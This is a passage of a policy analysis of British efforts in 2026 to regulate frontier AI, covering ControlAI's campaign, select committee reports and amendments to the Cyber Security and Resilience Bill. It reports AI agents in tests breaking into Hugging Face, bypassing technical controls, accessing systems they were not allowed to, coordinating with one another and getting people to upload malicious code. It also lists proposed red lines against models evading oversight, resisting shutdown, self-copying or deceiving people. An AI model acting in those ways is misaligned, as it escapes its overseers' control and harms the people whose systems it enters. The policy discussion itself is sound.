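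| Independent | Iqbal Mohamed MP, Shockat Adam MP | Asked for an AI bill in Westminster Hall |
| Crossbench | Baroness Kidron | Signed ControlAI's statement |

Support came from a wide range of parties, but a few people did much of the work, above all Sobel. Besides introducing ControlAI's bill, he sat on the human rights committee when Birtwistle gave evidence and later became its chair. Six days after he introduced the bill, the committee published a report calling for AI legislation and a single regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The report was far more than one MP's opinion, since the committee's members came from several parties and had heard many witnesses. Still, the bill, the amendment and the report are not entirely independent signs of pressure.

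### Money and access

ControlAI does not name its funders on the page about its UK work. In 2025 and early 2026 it had nine to 15 full-time staff, about three of whom focused on UK politicians. Its published results also serve as fundraising material. Miotti's post ends with an appeal to donors, and lgonza recommends that donors give ControlAI more. In the same post, lgonza discloses that some ControlAI staff founded Torchbearer Community and that ControlAI was able to comment on a draft. Readers can check the number of signatories because ControlAI lists supporters' names on its website, but its claims to have caused debates or articles call for more caution.

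The AI industry has far better access to ministers than campaigners do. According to lgonza's post, official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their supporters. Of these, 314 were at DSIT, or about five a week. ControlAI had roughly one meeting with a minister, and none at DSIT. Google and its AI laboratory had 37 meetings at DSIT, compared with 28 for everyone outside the industry combined.

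The post gives the overall ratio at DSIT as 8.7 industry voices to one from outside industry, although 314 meetings to 28 would be more than 11 to one, so the ratio must rest on a different count of some groups. The imbalance is large either way, but it doesn't show that the companies talked ministers out of a bill. A technology department has many reasons to meet technology companies, on subjects from data centres to public services, and ControlAI had chosen to concentrate on backbenchers. Still, ministers heard the companies' concerns every week, while campaigners mostly had to reach them through Parliament.

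Some links between government and industry go beyond meetings. In September 2026 Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of the research funder ARIA. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between ARIA and Anthropic. Earlier that year, in January, the government announced a scheme, backed by $1 million from Meta, to bring AI specialists into Whitehall for a year to build tools for public services. The Labour peer who warned about superintelligence congratulated ministers on the scheme.

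Research bodies can also have ties to industry. For example, AI company staff contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper on the bill. People who build frontier models know things about testing them that outsiders do not, so their involvement is not in itself a reason to dismiss the paper.

### What a signature is worth

Signing ControlAI's statement doesn't commit anyone to vote for a particular law, and its supporters don't all want the same one. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would include "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI, as well as guardrails and formal recognition of the threat. Lake wants a global ban on superintelligence, while Dodds has focused on testing.

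The total of 125 also overstates the campaign's strength at Westminster, because it includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who cannot vote on a UK bill. The other 93 were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons.

Fewer people signed when the request was more specific. Over 70 MPs and peers signed the September letter in favour of Sobel's bill, while 11 MPs had joined him in sponsoring his amendment in March. An amendment does not need many sponsors, so the small number does not mean that the rest refused. But some people who signed a general statement would probably hesitate to support a ban with prison sentences attached.

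In lgonza's view, ControlAI ran one of the fastest and cheapest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. By number of MPs, the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, was faster. It signed up 87 in about a year, nearly twice as many as ControlAI did in 16 months, but it had a sympathetic press and a cause that every MP already understood. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, and people had told García Martínez that no politician would accept such strong wording. ControlAI's signatures are good evidence that a politician can now talk about the danger without seeming eccentric.

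They are much weaker evidence that Parliament would pass a bill. Friends of the Earth began campaigning for a climate change law in 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs (nearly two-thirds of the Commons) signed a motion in support, and the government announced a bill within 18 months. ControlAI's campaign has far fewer MPs and letters behind it.

A smaller group can still cause trouble for a government if its members are willing to rebel. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for an EU referendum. Labour MPs who signed ControlAI's statement would also have to decide whether to rebel if their own ministers opposed a vote on frontier AI.

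## What parliamentary committees recommended in 2026

Labour MPs who want a frontier AI bill can put pressure on ministers through select committees without rebelling. In autumn 2026, three committees chaired by Labour MPs took up the issue. Chi Onwurah wrote to the government as chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The Joint Committee on Human Rights and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee each published a report calling for new law. By 6 December, ministers had taken up some of the committees' ideas but had not agreed to a frontier AI bill.

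### Onwurah's letter

Onwurah wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, on 4 September, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, she asked what the break-in meant for the UK's safety framework, whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate, and how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests. Most importantly for the campaign, she asked whether ministers still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or were considering statutory requirements.

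Onwurah wanted a reply by 18 September. Chris McDonald (2026), the science minister, replied that day but dealt only with Matt Clifford's plan to chair the research funder ARIA while working for Anthropic, not with AI safety. Clifford had decided on 6 September, two days after Onwurah's letter, to resign from ARIA, saying he did not want his new job to distract from its work. McDonald let him stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover, on the understanding that ARIA and Anthropic would not agree any partnerships in the meantime.

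On AI safety, McDonald wrote only that Narayan would "respond separately". Neither Narayan nor the committee appears to have published a reply by early December.

However, Narayan had already told Parliament a good deal about the summer's incidents. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement of 7 September, described cases reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. AI agents had bypassed technical controls, accessed systems they were not meant to and coordinated with one another, in one case with hundreds of them doing so over several days. Some had tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

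He asked MPs to bear in mind that all the incidents began in testing or development environments, some of which had deliberately weak safeguards. He said existing good practice, together with comprehensive monitoring, "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

This was a fair answer to Onwurah's question about what the break-in meant. It also strengthens the case for a law, although Narayan did not draw that conclusion. If known precautions would have prevented the incidents, the organisations running the agents had failed to take them. Narayan added that the organisations affected had all met the cybersecurity standards in their own countries. The developers, by contrast, were largely free to choose their own precautions. However, a duty on companies would not have covered one of the incidents, which was the Institute's own.

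Narayan said the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents. He said he would also consider whether official cybersecurity standards needed to be clearer or stronger on autonomous systems. He announced no new duty on frontier developers and did not say whether voluntary commitments were still enough. His statement of 12 October went slightly further on reporting, saying that the government was considering how organisations could report near misses.

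### The human rights committee's report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights began working on AI in July 2025, long before the summer's incidents. It held ten public evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s ‘deregulatory’ AI approach won’t protect human rights*, expert witnesses warned the committee that the government's approach would not deal with harms that can spread widely, and could leave the public with even less say.

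Narayan and executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence at the last session, in February 2026. The minister said that Britain would capture the opportunity of AI only if people trusted and adopted it, according to the UK Parliament transcript. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that the companies wanted more consistent regulatory standards around the world. That is a reasonable request from a global company, but it also suits a company that would rather not have a British law soon. Andy Burnham took a similar position as prime minister in November.

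The committee published its report on 14 September. Most of its examples concern AI that people already encounter, often without knowing it. Members heard about sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and cameras that scan faces in public places without consent. They also heard that the profiling of prison inmates disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. People can hardly challenge a decision if they don't know a machine was involved, and even the organisation using the system may be unable to explain the result.

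The committee's strongest point for the frontier AI campaign is its finding that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, the organisations that put AI systems to use. For example, if a council buys a system to detect benefit fraud and it wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others, the contract may leave the council to pay for the damage, even though the fault lies in training data that the council has never seen and could not have corrected. The committee wanted whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it.

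Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, explains that everyone in the supply chain of a high-risk system would have to take reasonable care to prevent harm, with the level of care depending on their role and the seriousness of the risk. The council would still have to check how its staff used the results.

Rijo counts 20 recommendations in the report. The main ones would require the government to introduce an AI bill that would:

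- sort AI systems by risk, with light duties for uses such as shopping and much heavier ones for dangerous systems
- require approval before anyone supplied or used a system that posed a high risk to human rights
- make organisations say when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and explain what it is for
- ban subliminal techniques, the inference of emotions and some uses of profiling and biometric data
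- put the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified, fully into effect.

*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a new, independent oversight body that would enforce the law. The body would have its own statutory basis and act as the central place for people to raise concerns. It could write codes of practice, demand transparency and impose sanctions. The committee noted that no regulator can currently test an AI system before release or prevent the release of one that poses an unacceptable risk.

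The committee's strongest recommendation was on superintelligence. It proposed prohibiting the development and supply of very powerful systems that risk causing widespread, very serious harm, including those able to escape effective human control. This is much stricter than Labour's manifesto promise and close to the aim of Alex Sobel's bill. Sobel chairs the committee, but Lord Alton chaired the meeting of ten members that agreed the report.

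Such a ban would be hard to apply. A developer can't be certain before training a model whether people will be able to control it, so Parliament or a regulator would have to decide how much risk is too much. The committee proposed a public consultation on the exact list of banned practices, which could settle this but would take time.

The government had until 14 November to respond. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports on its web page *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed "with no commitments". It isn't clear from the page whether ministers replied without promising anything or didn't reply at all. Privacy International and other organisations have since written to Burnham and Narayan to complain.

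### The hearing of 13 October

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject, though he had published an article in the Times. He did not promise a bill but said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

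Byrne's committee then invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence. In its notice, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), the committee said it might ask whether the law should require independent testing of models or leave that decision to companies. It might also ask whether the companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, including deceptive behaviour by a model and signs that human control was failing, and what would stop competition between companies or countries from driving safety standards down.

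The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists three panels for the hearing. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, appeared on the first panel with the AI researcher Aengus Lynch and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution.

Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high" (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). He had resigned because he no longer believed that OpenAI would build superintelligence responsibly. He said that he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public and that the company had blocked the publication of some internal research and forecasts. Adler described resistance within OpenAI to calling its technology dangerous.

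Neither man could say much about OpenAI's current practice. Adler left in late 2024 and accepted that the culture may have changed since. Their evidence is more useful in explaining why somebody outside a company needs to be able to check its account of its own risks. If staff soften what they publish, neither the government nor the public can safely rely on that account.

The committee put this evidence to the second panel, made up of policy executives from the four companies: Lord Booth-Smith, a member of the House of Lords, for Anthropic; Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI; Owen Larter for Google DeepMind; and Rob Sherman for Meta. Byrne said afterwards that he had heard "disarray among the tech giants" over the rules needed to keep people safe, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).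 Byrne had an interest in making the hearing sound dramatic, but if the companies do disagree about regulation, ministers can't assume that the industry would be united in its response to a bill.

Henry de Zoete, a director of the AI Security Institute, appeared last, with Cat Little, the most senior civil servant at the Cabinet Office, and Alexandra Jones from the business department. According to Byrne, senior officials admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act". This was more than two years after Labour's election victory, and is consistent with Narayan's letter, in which every option was still open.

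The next day the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term inquiry. Most inquiries end with a report, but this one will stay open so that MPs can return to unanswered questions and check whether ministers and companies have kept their promises.

### The ten gaps

The committee published the inquiry's first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. The committee's 11 members are seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats.

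The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made an economic argument for regulation. Using estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, it put the potential gain from AI at up to £38 billion in extra output a year. That is the top of the OECD's range, and the bottom would give about £12 billion. The committee argued that Britain will get these benefits only if people and businesses trust AI, and that the summer's incidents had damaged that trust. It also thought Britain could export its expertise in testing AI. But the OECD's estimates cover the benefits of AI in general and do not show how much of the gain depends on a safety law.

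The committee also made a security argument, citing a warning by Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, about hostile groups' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, new methods of attack and biological weapons. It added that using AI to find software flaws protects essential services only if somebody can identify the affected systems and install the fixes.

The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework and makes recommendations on each. The government did not reply formally before early December, but on 30 November Burnham set out four principles for AI: control at every level, transparency, independent verification and "AI for good". Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed much of the report, according to the transcript Byrne published. The table compares the principles with the gaps and omits the powers over AI companies that ministers proposed in October through the Cyber Security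 and Resilience Bill.

| Gap | Position in November 2026 | Nearest of Burnham's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | Each company sets its own thresholds | None |
| Legal powers to see models | The Institute sees what developers choose to share | Independent verification, in part |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Developers choose who checks their claims | Independent verification |
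| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Developers set their own | Control at every level |
| Safety evidence before release | Developers decide what to publish and when | Transparency, in part |
| Mandatory incident reporting | No general duty on developers | Transparency |
| Power to restrict or halt a model | No regulator can block a release | Control at every level, in part |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public | AI for good, in part |
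| Liability and redress | Developers can pass liability to their customers | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Insufficient, in the committee's view | None |

Defining acceptable harm comes first because officials need an agreed limit before they can judge a test result. The committee thinks the government must make such decisions, because it answers to Parliament, and should draw on scientific advice. To set that limit, ministers would have to state publicly how much danger they are prepared to accept, which most politicians dislike doing.

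Closing the gaps on access, verification and safety evidence would have different effects. A legal right to see models would let British officials run their own tests. Independent verification would have an outsider check tests that a company had already run. A duty to produce safety evidence would put most of the work on the company, which would have to show that its model was acceptable before releasing it. Officials could then handle more models, but they would depend more on the company's honesty unless they could also check the evidence.

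A developer can use a model to build the next one before releasing either, so controls on internal use would address a danger that a law covering only releases would miss. If a company does this work in California, a duty to report incidents might be the most Britain could enforce.

Safeguards for models with public weights have to come before publication, because a later order to halt the models would achieve little. A regulator might reasonably demand more evidence about a model that nobody can withdraw than about one that runs only on its developer's servers.

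The last two gaps concern what happens after something has gone wrong. Better liability rules would let people claim against the company that harmed them, and would give developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Whistleblower protection would help people in the position Kokotajlo and Adler described.

Burnham's principles cover most of the committee's list in some form. However, the committee asked for powers and duties, while Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation. He said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories, but did not say that companies would have to let them in.

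Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that he had spoken to the leading companies and that some people there wanted intervention. That is encouraging, but a company that wants intervention can still object to an inspector who publishes what it would prefer to keep private. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, ruled out a law requiring independent tests.

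### Five approaches and a separate regulator

The committee did not think that one kind of law would be enough. It suggested that Britain may need five approaches together:

- specific laws and regulations to deal with known risks
- a general legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies for the public
- criminal penalties for people who misuse models to do harm
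- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

Each proposal makes up for a weakness in the others. A specific rule is easy to follow but covers only dangers that someone has foreseen. A general duty to prevent harm would also cover new dangers, but companies would not know exactly what it required until a regulator or court had decided some cases. Digital rights mostly help people after they have been harmed. Criminal penalties may deter fraudsters, but they don't address an AI agent that exceeds its instructions when nobody intended harm. A convention could cover developers abroad if their governments joined it.

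The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This is sensible, but it gives ministers a lot to do before they reach a bill. They could accept the recommendation, spend a year on the strategy and introduce nothing. The bill had already stalled once, in June 2025, when ministers made it broader. Ministers could legislate for a power to see models and a duty to report incidents without first working out a full theory of digital rights.

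One reason to keep the regulator separate from the AI Security Institute is that the committee wants to protect the Institute's voluntary cooperation with companies. Another is that the committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts. On that view, the Institute should find out what a model can do, and someone with political authority should decide how to respond.

This is in some tension with having an independent regulator. If ministers decided on each model themselves, a company could lobby them to approve its model, or a foreign government could pressure them. Parliament and ministers could instead set the limits in advance and leave the regulator to apply them to individual models without asking permission. The human rights committee's oversight body would also be new and separate, but it would have a much wider remit, covering AI of every kind.

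### One bill or two

The two reports' recommendations overlap on several parts of a frontier AI bill. Both committees think developers now avoid too much responsibility, and both want somebody to be able to stop a dangerous system. Some powers would serve the aims of both reports. A regulator needs access to a model to find out whether it discriminates or whether it can help with a cyberattack. Rules that stopped developers from passing all liability to their customers would help both someone wrongly accused of fraud because of an algorithm and a hospital that had bought a model with a hidden security flaw.

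Both reports also cover rights and security. The human rights committee wants to ban uncontrollable superintelligence, and the Business Committee includes digital rights among its approaches.

It is difficult to decide which systems the bill should cover. Labour promised to regulate a handful of companies, and a law with a high threshold for computing power would do that. But it would miss most of the human rights committee's examples, because scanning faces and ranking employees don't require a frontier model. A bill that covered those uses would apply to thousands of employers, police forces and small software firms, and each group would want changes to it.

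The security case is that Parliament should give the government more power over private companies, while the human rights case is partly about what public authorities do themselves. Rijo notes that the committee's examples included police use of AI to predict crime, live biometric checks on people in public, and searches for benefit fraud. An arm of the Cabinet Office could plausibly test whether a model can help with weapons, but it would be a poor choice to judge whether the police had broken the law. The AI Security Institute also stopped looking at bias in 2025, so it no longer does the research needed for the human rights work.

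Another difficulty is how much to disclose. A person who has lost a job or a benefit needs a clear explanation of how AI was involved. Security testers often have to keep their findings confidential, at least until a developer has fixed the problem, because attackers could exploit a published weakness. One Act could provide for both explanation and confidentiality, but it would have to state which rule applied when a system raised both concerns.

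A short bill for frontier developers would be much easier to pass, and its supporters can point to what happened when ministers tied AI safety to copyright. Human rights groups have good reason to be wary of a short bill, because after one AI Act ministers might well say they had dealt with AI and never return to the subject. The best compromise is probably a frontier bill that includes the access and liability rules that help both causes and leaves the list of banned uses to a second bill. This would give the human rights committee only part of what it asked for.

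### What ministers have to do after a report

By convention, the government has two months to respond to a select committee report, but it faces no formal penalty for missing the deadline. Its response to *Guardrails for growth* is due by 18 January 2027.

A favourable government response may not lead to action. In its reply to an earlier Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report on the governance of AI, the government said it would place the Institute on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It has still not done so.

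Committees are better at getting information than at getting laws passed. Within six weeks in autumn 2026, Onwurah obtained a detailed account of how the government had handled Clifford's conflict of interest, and Byrne got senior officials to admit that ministers had no settled plan. Such answers can embarrass a government into acting, and they give other MPs something definite to quote. But ministers can avoid even a committee's questions. In the letter to Narayan, Onwurah asked directly whether voluntary commitments were sufficient, and three months later the public record contained no direct answer.

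Committees have more influence when Parliament is considering a relevant bill, because their members can propose amendments and use the evidence they have gathered in debates. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in October that it would compare the protections proposed in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with its witnesses' evidence on safety testing and incident reporting.

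## The attempt to regulate AI through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Campaigners who wanted rules for AI in 2026 had no AI bill to amend, so they tried to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (CSR Bill). Ministers introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). It is meant to keep hospitals, power stations and water companies running when somebody attacks their computers. To stay within its scope, campaigners had to present each AI proposal as a matter of cybersecurity. Ministers rejected these proposals until the autumn, then tabled a clause of their own.

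### What the bill regulates

The CSR Bill would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told peers in July that these rules apply to operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and to some digital service providers. The digital services are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. These organisations must manage the risks to the computer systems behind their services and report serious incidents to a regulator.

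The bill would extend the rules to several new groups:

- data centres above a certain electrical capacity
- managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems
- companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use
- critical suppliers, whose failure could disrupt an essential service.

The bill would also tighten incident reporting. An organisation would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks, would get copies.

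The bill's most useful change for the AI campaign is that it covers incidents that do little visible damage, which the existing rules can miss. A water company, for example, would have to report a significant incident affecting the security of its systems even if the water supply was not interrupted. The report would go to the company's regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, but the company would not have to tell the AI Security Institute. If AI agents had broken in, their developer would not have to explain what had gone wrong.

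The bill would cover frontier developers only in some of their roles. Google and Microsoft come under the 2018 rules as cloud providers, and the bill would cover developers that operate large data centres in Britain. In both cases, the regulator would check how well the company protects its own systems, but not whether its models could help someone attack other people's systems.

A developer that sells a model to a hospital might also be a critical supplier. A regulator would have to designate the developer individually, after deciding that a failure could disrupt the hospital's services and seriously affect the economy or daily life. The bill as introduced covers only companies that supply an operator directly, so a developer whose model reached the hospital inside another company's software would probably not be covered.

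The minister told peers that the government regulates "only where we must" and had kept the bill's scope precise for that reason. A precise scope makes sense for a law on essential services, since each extra organisation must pay to comply and a regulator must supervise it. But it left campaigners to choose between stretching the bill far beyond its purpose and settling for part of what they wanted.

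### Reporting incidents that involve AI

In January 2026, PauseAI UK sent MPs evidence on gaps in incident reporting, with draft amendments. Parliament published the evidence on 3 February, alongside submissions from banks, insurers and energy companies, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

Two days later, the committee of MPs examining the bill reached the reporting clause, and a member proposed amendments on incidents involving autonomous systems. The minister acknowledged the risks of AI but objected that the amendments would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. The bill was "technology-agnostic", and the government was dealing with AI mainly at the point of use and through the Institute, according to the transcript in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*. The MP withdrew the amendment.

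The minister's argument was reasonable for emergencies. A hospital that has lost its patient records needs the same help whether an AI agent or a criminal with a stolen password caused the problem, and staff may not know the cause within 72 hours. But reports also help other organisations avoid the same fault. If one hospital's AI system fails in an unusual way, other users of the same model need to know, and someone has to collect the reports to notice a pattern. A question about AI on the reporting form would have served that purpose without giving AI priority over other dangers.

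### Sobel's emergency shutdown powers

In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that went much further. New clause 12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026), would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving themselves the power to shut down a data centre or an AI system that it runs. Sobel proposed it with 11 sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives (one of them George Freeman, a former science minister), Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed.

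A minister could use the power only in an emergency, which the clause defined narrowly. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised a relevant computer network or system
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether on its own or under somebody's direction
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security or severe harm to many people.

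Much of the clause dealt with preparation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order, keep a secure line open to the minister and practise for an emergency. Before restarting after a shutdown, they would have to report what had happened and take steps to prevent a repeat. Breaking these rules would be a crime. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order, and an affected company could ask the High Court to cancel the order or award compensation.

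Sobel also wanted a report to Parliament every six months on what might cause such an emergency. The reports would have to cover AI that can escape human oversight, including "superintelligent AI". This would have given ControlAI, which advised on the amendment, official recognition of its main concern.

The rules on preparation are the best part of the clause, because a government that orders a shutdown during an attack needs the operator to have practised one. But an order would have had little effect on a model that ran on foreign servers. The clause also would not have helped in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because that incident fell far below the catastrophic threshold. Switching off an AI system could also harm the services that ministers were trying to protect, if a hospital or an electricity network depended on it.

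The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) shows that MPs debated new clause 12 on 16 June together with other proposed additions to the bill. They did not vote on it. They held three votes on other amendments that day, and the government won the vote on a digital sovereignty strategy by 255 to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The government would almost certainly have defeated Sobel's clause too. The bill finished its Commons stages the same day and went to the Lords, where the government has no majority.

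### What peers tried to add

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed the most ambitious changes. Her simplest amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have added "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of digital services. Like search engines and cloud providers, AI companies would then have had to manage risks to their systems and report incidents to the Information Commission, the data protection regulator.

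Kidron described this as a probing amendment, which members use to make a minister explain what a bill covers. She first asked about large language models and chatbots. In a later edition of the list, UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) for 26 August, the question also covers AI agents, and the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones appears as a new supporter. The rules on digital services exempt small firms, but Kidron proposed letting the Commission or the Institute apply them to a small firm whose service posed an unusually large risk.

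Another of her amendments would have set "red lines" for these AI services. A company would have had to show that its product could not:

- evade human oversight or resist being shut down
- copy or improve itself, or acquire computing power, to an extent that threatened the data in a system
- carry out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure by itself, or greatly speed them up
- support terrorists, hostile states or others who wanted to attack that infrastructure, including with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons
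- deceive or manipulate people on a large scale.

The final item covered any other ability that would compromise the security of data or services. The Institute would have had to assess and approve the product before anyone could make it available in the United Kingdom.

This clause would have required a test before release and let a body refuse permission, which was much of what campaigners wanted from a frontier AI bill. It was too strict to work as written. Read literally, it might have kept every frontier model out of Britain, because testers can hardly prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and a model that writes good software can give at least some support to an attacker.

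It would also have applied to AI products without frontier capabilities, such as a large retailer's customer service chatbot, if they met the definition of a digital service. The Institute would have had to approve these too, without an Act giving it extra staff, an appeals procedure or a permanent existence.

Kidron and Clement-Jones also revived Sobel's shutdown powers in a version that dealt better with foreign models. Their version put duties on AI providers as well as data centre operators. A provider was anyone who deployed AI systems on a substantial scale, including by making them available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom. A Californian company that ran its model on American servers would therefore have had to prepare for a British order. People who broke the rules could have faced up to two years in prison.

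Other peers wanted smaller changes that would have given the Institute a role in law without making it a regulator. Lord Tarassenko proposed that digital service providers follow guidance from the Institute when they rely on AI. Baroness Harding wanted organisations to send a final report on each incident, including its likely root cause, within a month. For digital services, she would have let the Institute request an update before then. Her amendments would have produced much of the information PauseAI UK had asked for, but companies would still not have had to identify AI as the cause.

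Some amendments would have made the bill less useful for regulating AI. The bill counts any event capable of doing harm as an "incident". Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to limit the term to events likely to do harm, which would have excluded many near misses. Lord Ravensdale wanted to stop regulators from designating a company as a critical supplier merely because it supplied one operator. A developer whose only customer was one hospital would then have stayed outside the rules.

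The government tabled its own amendments in August, which would let it order essential services to stop using technology from vendors that pose a risk to national security, as MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) reports. The amendments were meant to reduce dependence on hostile states and do not mention AI. In principle, though, ministers could use a power like this to keep a dangerous model out of hospitals and power stations without any authority over its developer.

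Peers discussed the bill in Grand Committee on 1 and 3 September. A Grand Committee does not hold votes, so an amendment fails if any member objects. According to reports on 2 September, the minister rejected bringing AI developers into the bill's scope.

### The change of course in October

Ministers reversed that position within seven weeks. On 7 September Narayan told Parliament about AI agents that had escaped their limits during tests. That day, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that peers were calling for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, and argued that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. Later in September the government refused to support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

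On 12 October, Narayan confirmed in his statement to Parliament that the government was considering changes to the CSR Bill itself to ensure that organisations understand and protect themselves against AI-related cyber risks and loss of control. He gave three examples: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI risks that run across several organisations, and investigating AI incidents properly so that others can learn from them.

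Narayan also said that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess and manage the risks. In February the government had opposed singling out AI in the CSR Bill. Narayan did not explain the change, but he referred in his statement to AI agents acting beyond their instructions, and there had been several examples that summer. Peers had also shown that they would keep raising the subject, and the government could lose a vote in the Lords. The bill was also convenient because it was nearly finished, so ministers did not have to find time for a new one.

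The statement promised only to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators of essential services. The next day, Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asked whether the new pledges went far enough. The government tabled its amendment on 19 October, a week after the statement, leaving very little time to consult anybody about the wording.

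### What the government's clause would allow

According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. This is close to Narayan's third example. Smith, writing in the online magazine UnHerd, gives a much more dramatic account, in which ministers could largely decide for themselves when to inspect an AI company, examine its products or make it run its own tests.

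Both accounts can be right, because Telecompaper describes what the government wants the powers for and Smith describes what ministers could do with them. To find out why an agent broke into a hospital's network, an investigator might need to see the developer's records, run the model again and ask the developer to repeat its own tests. A later minister could use the same powers for other purposes unless the clause or the regulations under it prevented this.

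Smith reports that the clause would reach AI companies anywhere in the world through their connection to essential services. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could fall under the bill as critical suppliers. In Smith's view, this could happen even if the operator built its system on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

That last example stretches the idea of a supplier. Someone who publishes a model for anyone to download may not know that a British energy company is using it, has no contract with the company, and provides no continuing service that could be interrupted. Under the bill as introduced, a critical supplier also had to supply the operator directly. A regulator might more reasonably deal with the energy company, which chose the model and decided what to let it control. Even if the clause covered the developer,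 British officials would struggle to inspect a laboratory in China that had no staff or customers in Britain.

They would have more influence over an American developer with British customers, because it would have sales to lose. The approach would not be entirely new to foreign companies, since the 2018 rules already require some digital providers based abroad to appoint a UK representative. Inspecting a foreign company's offices is harder, however, and would usually need the company's consent or its government's help.

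The clause would give ministers three kinds of power over a company within its reach:

- **Inspection** could let officials check how the company monitors its agents, and whether its own account of an incident is accurate.
- **Government testing** could give the AI Security Institute, or another body that ministers chose, access to a model that its developer did not want to share.
- **Tests by the developer** would put the cost on the company, but officials would depend on its honesty unless they could check the results.

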